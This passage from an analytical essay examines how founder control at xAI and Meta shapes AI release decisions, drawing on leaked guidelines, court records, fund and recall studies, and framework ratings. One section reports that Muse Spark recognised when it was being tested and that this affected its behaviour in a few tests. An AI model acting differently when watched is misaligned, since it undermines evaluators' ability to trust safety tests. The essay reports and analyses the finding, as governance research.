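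According to the same prospectus, SpaceX needs a licence from the FAA to launch its Starship rocket. After several failed test flights, the company could not fly again until the agency had determined that the fault did not affect public safety and had approved the fixes. Musk has as much control over Starship as over Grok, but he cannot launch Starship without the FAA's approval. Grok needed no such licence, so nobody outside SpaceX could impose a delay before its release, and Musk's control meant that nobody inside the company could either.

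### Meta's framework and its automated reviews

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. Version 1.1 divided the process into three stages: plan, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. Meta said a central review kept senior decision-makers involved. If a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, Meta would not release it until engineers had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe, Meta would stop developing it.

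In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it hopes will make its decisions more transparent. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework more rigorous than the original. Neither framework changes Zuckerberg's control over releases, since he can replace any senior manager who takes part in the decision.

Most of Meta's launches are not new frontier models and go through a different process. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of Meta's product risk reviews. Until then, human assessors had to approve changes to Instagram or WhatsApp before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm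 for itself that it had met them.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine "novel and complex issues". The documents indicated that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying that automation had reduced the need for them, according to Business Insider.

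Automation makes sense for a company that ships thousands of small changes, because it can't give each one a proper human review, and tired reviewers may approve almost anything. But if a team describes a risky change as routine, or doesn't recognise the risk, the change may get no independent human review. Launches used to wait for an assessor, but under the plan they would go ahead unless the questionnaire flagged a problem. For routine releases, this makes Meta more like a divisional company, despite its controlling founder.

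### Who approved the chatbot guidelines

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. The chatbots could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They could also produce false medical information and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

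Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had all approved the guidelines, as had its chief ethicist. Their approval suggests that requiring more signatures is not enough to make a company careful. Several independent reviewers, each able to refuse, should almost certainly have blocked a passage about romantic talk with children. Perhaps few of them read all 200 pages, or each assumed that another department had checked that section.

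Meta's reviewers may also have known what Zuckerberg wanted. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that he had scolded managers for introducing chatbot companions too cautiously and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that account. No public evidence shows that he approved or even saw the guidelines. But reviewers who know that the founder dislikes restrictions, and that nobody can replace him, have less reason to propose them.

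Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, after a US senator opened an investigation and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Meta took these steps after the chatbots were already public, so they don't count as examples of a safety check delaying a release.

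### Zuckerberg's decisions in court documents

Lawsuits over children's safety show more directly how Zuckerberg makes decisions. In January 2026, Reuters reported on documents from a case brought by New Mexico that concern Meta's planning of its chatbot companions two years earlier. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic AI characters that were under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed.

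According to notes from a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to emphasise choice and "non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. In a separate message, an employee said that safety staff had pushed for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI product's managers had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". New Mexico's attorney general presented this as Zuckerberg overruling his safety staff.

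Stone replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents. He pointed out that they also showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-age romantic characters. Most of the evidence is second-hand, because colleagues were describing Zuckerberg's views. He seems to have accepted his staff's most serious objection, which was to the under-age characters, and rejected some of the broader restrictions.

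A clearer, older case began in 2019, when Instagram temporarily banned camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Senior staff later proposed making the ban permanent to protect users' mental health. According to a complaint by Massachusetts, unsealed in 2023, Zuckerberg refused in April 2020, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, replied that she would support his decision but did not think it was the right one. Meta says it bans filters that directly promote cosmetic surgery.

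This meets the full definition of an override. The reviewers had made a recommendation, Zuckerberg rejected it in writing, and a colleague put her disagreement on record. He also required proof of harm before restricting the product, just as NASA's managers required Thiokol's engineers to prove the danger before the Challenger launch. The danger at Meta was much smaller, and his concern about paternalism was reasonable. But the case shows that senior colleagues did not have a veto, even when they agreed with each other.

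### Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised lab. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the model had been extensively evaluated under the new framework before deployment. Meta also promised a Safety and Preparedness Report on the results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. Meta investigated, found some signs that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in a few tests, and concluded that it was not a reason to block the release.

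That conclusion may have been right, especially for a model less capable than its main rivals. Still, companies rarely record, as Meta did, that they considered holding a model because of a specific finding and decided not to. Meta did not say who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed.

In September Meta followed this with Muse, a personal agent that can act for its users online. A separate system called Sentinel either allows each action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sentinel restricts the agent after release, which could reduce harm from faults that reviewers miss.

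### Can a secure founder afford to wait?

A founder with a majority of the votes is also better placed than anyone to delay a release. An ordinary chief executive who cancelled a flagship model might face opposition from investors and the board, but Musk or Zuckerberg could cancel one and remain in charge.

Zuckerberg has shown that he can bear large financial costs. In November 2017, after Russian interference on Facebook, he told investors that new spending on security would significantly reduce profits and that protecting users mattered more than profits. The following July, the company's shares fell 19 per cent in a day after it forecast slower growth and rising costs, but he kept his job. He has since spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite investors' complaints. Delaying an AI model by three months would probably cost far less.

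But the same power let Zuckerberg change course in January 2025, when he ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its moderation rules, saying the company had made too many mistakes and removed too much content. Nobody else at Meta could have kept the earlier policy in place. Musk's record is also uneven. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2024 he supported a California bill to regulate them. Neither position led to a known delay at xAI.

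xAI and Meta have both delayed models. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse Spark, then known inside the company as Avocado, because it trailed rival models. A Meta executive conceded some of those gaps when the model was released, according to Quartz (2026). Musk first promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025, then moved it to 2026. As far as is publicly known, all these delays were for performance or further training, not safety.

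Meta's closest case to a safety hold is Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second sample. Meta announced it in June 2023 but withheld the model and its code because of the potential for misuse, while giving away many of its other models. No safety finding is known to have changed a plan to release Voicebox, so it only partly fits the definition of a safety hold. In 2021, Meta paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13 after press reports about the app's effects on teenagers caused an outcry. This did change an existing plan, but public pressure probably mattered more than an internal review.

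No comparable case is known at xAI. Its quickest action was to turn off Grok's text replies in July 2025, though the harm had already occurred. The shutdown shows how fast a founder-controlled company can move once the founder wants it to.

One reason for the lack of safety delays may be that both labs have usually been behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A weaker model is less likely to cross a dangerous threshold, and a lab trying to catch up has more reason to hurry. Founder control may therefore explain less about their frontier models than it seems to. But being behind does little to excuse the sexualised images or the chatbot guidelines, because neither involved a frontier ability and staff at both companies had reportedly warned about the risks in advance.

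## What studies of many firms and ratings of labs add

The AI cases are too few to separate the effect of decision structure from the effects of competition, law and personality. Studies of hundreds of companies can separate these effects better, although they concern share purchases and product recalls, not AI releases.

### A test on 609 mutual funds

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's reviewer model. It examined 153,457 share purchases by 609 mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds in the United States must regularly disclose their holdings, so a researcher can see which shares the managers bought, which they passed over, and which choices proved to be mistakes.

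Csaszar sorted the funds using descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. He counted 324 funds with a single manager, 233 in which several managers had to agree on each purchase, and 52 in which each of several managers could buy without the others' approval. A research assistant who sorted the funds separately agreed with him 96 per cent of the time. When Morningstar listed several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they decided by consensus, so some of the 233 may be in the wrong group.

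In this study, Csaszar counted a false approval when a fund bought a share that then did worse than the average of those it might have bought, and a false rejection when it failed to buy one that did better. Csaszar compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same shares, and expressed the difference as a number of standard deviations.

| | Shares bought per quarter | False approvals, compared with chance | False rejections, compared with chance |
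|---|---|---|---|
| All managers must agree | 15.9 | +0.10 | −0.12 |
| One manager decides | 15.3 | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| Any manager can buy | 26.1 | +0.28 | −0.28 |

The consensus funds bought less, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones than the funds where any manager could buy, as the model predicts. The differences remained after Csaszar allowed for each fund's size, riskiness and type of investment. He calculates that reducing one kind of error by 0.15 would raise an annual return of 10 per cent to 11.3 per cent. But no structure reduced total error, because a decrease in one kind came with an almost equal increase in the other. Consensus is therefore better only where a false approval does more harm than a false rejection, which is probably true of a dangerous AI model.

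The single managers fell between the other two groups on both kinds of error, but Csaszar could not rule out chance as the reason they differed from the consensus funds. His study supports the contrast between needing everyone's approval and needing only one person's. It gives little reason to expect that a founder who decides alone will approve more bad projects than a committee that must agree.

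Structure explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in either kind of error. Csaszar argues that the effect should be larger elsewhere, because share prices are so hard to predict that almost nothing explains much of a fund's results. He also found that structure made no difference to decisions to sell shares. Fund managers told him that they deliberated over purchases but sold almost automatically, often at preset prices or for tax reasons. If the same is true of AI labs, a strict approval rule will have little effect on routine updates that nobody discusses.

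Funds hardly ever changed their structure, so Csaszar could not observe what happened when one did. Cautious managers may have preferred to work by consensus. Csaszar argues that both kinds of error cost a fund the same, so managers had little reason to prefer one error over the other.

A later study by Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia found that fund teams whose members had similar authority earned higher returns than hierarchical ones, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*. This is some evidence against having a dominant leader, but higher average returns don't show that the teams made fewer disastrous mistakes.

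### Founders, owners and recalls

Founders who run large companies seem to be more confident than other chief executives. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, studied American companies in the S&P 1500 from 2008 to 2012. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and the way they exercised their stock options suggested they thought their companies were undervalued. They were also more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out to be too high. The forecasts are the best evidence, since cheerful language may just be a matter of style. However, a founder who still runs a company of that size has probably seen earlier gambles succeed, which could make anyone confident.

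Other work links founders to greater risk. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found that S&P 1500 companies led by founders had higher operational risk but lower financial risk than other companies in the index. A survey of Chinese chief executives, *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, also found that founders took more risks, but the difference was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board. This fits poorly with the idea that founders become more reckless as their formal power grows.

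Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied product safety directly, following 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011 (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). The companies made food, drinks and medical devices, according to the NC State ERM Initiative's summary of the research, also titled *Throwing Caution to the Wind*. A company was more likely to recall a product in a given year if stock options had made up a larger share of its chief executive's pay over the previous two years. Options gain value when the share price rises, but their holder loses nothing when it falls.

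The link was weaker for founders. Adam Wowak called them "more or less immune" to it, according to Gilroy. The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. But the finding is about how founders respond to options, and doesn't establish that their products are safer. It is a reason to look at how an AI lab pays the executives below its founder, especially those responsible for launch dates.

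Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because a recall requires both a faulty product and a company willing to admit the fault. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) followed 125 companies through 307 changes of chief executive and 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. The researchers argue that long-serving chief executives may avoid recalls because they expect to take the blame, whereas new ones can blame their predecessors. Mayo cited Peloton's co-founder, John Foley, whose company hesitated to recall a dangerous treadmill, but said the data could not show whether such behaviour was conscious.

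Owners may also prevent more faults before a product goes on sale but be slower to admit the ones that remain. A research brief from the Smith School of Business reports that family-owned companies, and those whose managers owned a lot of shares, had fewer crises over harmful products. But *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (2023) found that chief executives with larger stakes recalled faulty medical devices more slowly, especially when the fault was severe. Reluctance to admit faults could also explain some of owners' apparent success at preventing them.

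Boards can also affect how quickly companies recall products. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 medical recalls at 92 companies, according to Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Boards with at least one woman announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards, a reduction of 35 per cent. The study compared each company with itself as its board's membership changed, which rules out permanent differences between companies as an explanation, but a company that appoints its first female director may also be changing in other ways.

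A mix of views among top managers may also help. *The Politics of Product Safety* found that companies with more liberal top managers had fewer serious medical recalls, while those with more conservative ones recalled products faster. Politically mixed teams had both advantages. This loosely fits the argument that reviewers are more useful when they don't all share the same blind spots.

These findings carry over to AI labs only in a general way. Most of them concern what companies do about a product already on sale, whereas a release gate has to work beforehand. Medical companies also have a regulator that defines a serious fault and classifies recalls by severity. The studies compare companies by their chief executives, owners and boards, not by whether safety staff report to a product division. The main evidence on that question is still individual cases such as Boeing's.

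### Scoring the labs' written rules

Several groups rate AI labs directly, mostly from what the labs publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. For each company and criterion, they give a score, their reasons and the quotations they relied on, so that others can check their judgement.

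The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The median fell furthest below best practice on governance, at 20 per cent compared with 75 per cent. Labs could therefore improve their governance rules substantially without new research, but better ways of measuring AI risk may still have to be invented.

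Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" about steps as serious as pausing development, so they could continue development without breaking their own rules. The evaluators think a company should commit to pausing if it cannot achieve the safeguards it requires. They also think it should define how much risk it will accept, but every company scored below 25 per cent on this. Without such a limit, a rule to release only models with "acceptable" risk lets whoever makes the decision determine what is acceptable.

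Few companies gave a senior person responsibility for risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent because they mentioned a related role but didn't describe it in detail.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a similar comparison of eight companies' rules with the EU's Code of Practice. The comparison describes the rules on risk governance but doesn't grade them. It uses almost the same six headings as Stelling and colleagues, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

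The institute could identify who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI whether to release or hold a model. Google listed several councils that might approve a plan. Meta referred to a leadership team without identifying its members, and xAI did not explain how it decides. The institute also found no body overseeing xAI's "risk owners". A lab can therefore assign an owner to every risk without making anyone responsible for the release decision.

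A lab with no published framework may still have useful rules. The institute found no published framework from the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. But Z.ai had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, and OpenAI had no equivalent written requirement.

Comparisons of labs can make a lab's checks look stronger than they are. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic's release decisions escalate to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy only required the company to inform them. Comparisons also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their frameworks since, and OpenAI has added a second one. In its Summer 2026 index, the institute still repeated the main criticism, that it is sometimes unclear who has authority to decide.

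### Do better rules go with more delays?

So far, labs with higher scores have not visibly delayed more releases. Anthropic scored highest in the evaluation by Stelling and colleagues, but its best-known acts of restraint either predated its policy or went beyond what the policy required. The two clearest delays were at OpenAI, under rules that let the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice. xAI and Meta, where the institute could not tell who decided, have no known safety delays. That fits the ratings, but it may also be because their models are less capable.

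Counting delays may understate how well a rule works, because a rule that gets safeguards built before launch, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4, improves safety without delaying the release. The ratings can overstate a rule's effect, since a company can score well for a rule it never uses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that documents may not reflect what companies do in practice.

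### What internal auditors would look for

Internal auditors could check whether an AI company follows its own rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unit that reports directly to the board and has access to internal records. Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks, but seven of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues evaluated scored zero for it.

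The proposed auditors would examine models, the systems around them, and the way people make decisions. For decisions, they would read the safety framework and unedited minutes of the board and risk committee, then look for specific events:

- a documented case in which the framework stopped or substantially changed a development or release decision
- a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern or a recorded dissent
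- a release that exceeded one of the company's own numerical limits

They would also confirm that the released model is the one that staff tested, using a cryptographic check that reveals any change to the weights. This would guard against the mistake Boeing made with MCAS, when it relied on an analysis done before a redesign.

Gomez and colleagues say auditors would need more than charts and policies, which show what a company intends. Interviews and incident records show how staff work around the rules under pressure. They think a yearly audit would suit decision-making, since reporting lines change less often than models. If a team released a model without the required approvals, auditors could do a special review in six to eight weeks. The company could use its own staff, outsiders or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture is the best balance, because outsiders add independence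 while employees keep control of the most sensitive material.

The evidence Gomez and colleagues draw from other industries shows that written rules can hide bad practice, but it gives less support to their remedy, internal audit. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had not fixed software flaws it knew about. At Boeing, audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Both are listed companies of the kind that normally have internal auditors, and the failures happened anyway. Gomez and colleagues do not compare accident rates between companies with and without internal audit.

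This kind of audit also couldn't stop a release, and most of its work would come after the release. Its influence would depend on the board that received the report. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Where a founder controls who sits on the board, as at Meta and SpaceX, the auditors would be reporting to people the founder can replace. The auditors could still create a record that a regulator or court might later obtain.

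### Five labs and a handful of delays

Five labs are too few to settle the question, even with perfect records. Suppose two of them were consensus-seeking, and those two held back models most often. Five labs form only ten possible pairs, so chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Studying releases instead of labs gives researchers more cases, but releases from the same lab aren't independent, since the same few people often decide them under the same rules. Even if decision structure explained 8 per cent of the variation in how labs handled releases, roughly ten times as much as it explained of the errors in Csaszar's funds, researchers would need about 90 independent releases, or 18 from each of five labs, to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

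A lab's structure can also change at the same time as other influences on its release speed. Google shortened its reviews and merged its laboratories within months of ChatGPT's success, so nobody can tell how much of its later speed came from the new structure rather than the fear that prompted it. OpenAI is a clearer comparison because its behaviour changed much more than its formal rules did between its hurried tests in 2024 and its delays in 2026.

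Outsiders also know much more about some labs than others. OpenAI's former executives and directors testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and no comparable trial has exposed disagreements inside Anthropic. Suppose two labs each held back ten models, and outsiders learned of five cases at one and one at the other. The first lab would look five times as cautious, but it could look reckless if the same leaks also revealed cases where it overrode safety checks.

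Companies' own statements don't correct this imbalance, because companies choose what to announce. For example, the account of why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra comes largely from OpenAI. Auditors or embedded evaluators could use the same method at every lab to count how often safety checks changed a release decision and how often the checks were overridden, but no lab is known to have published such a count.
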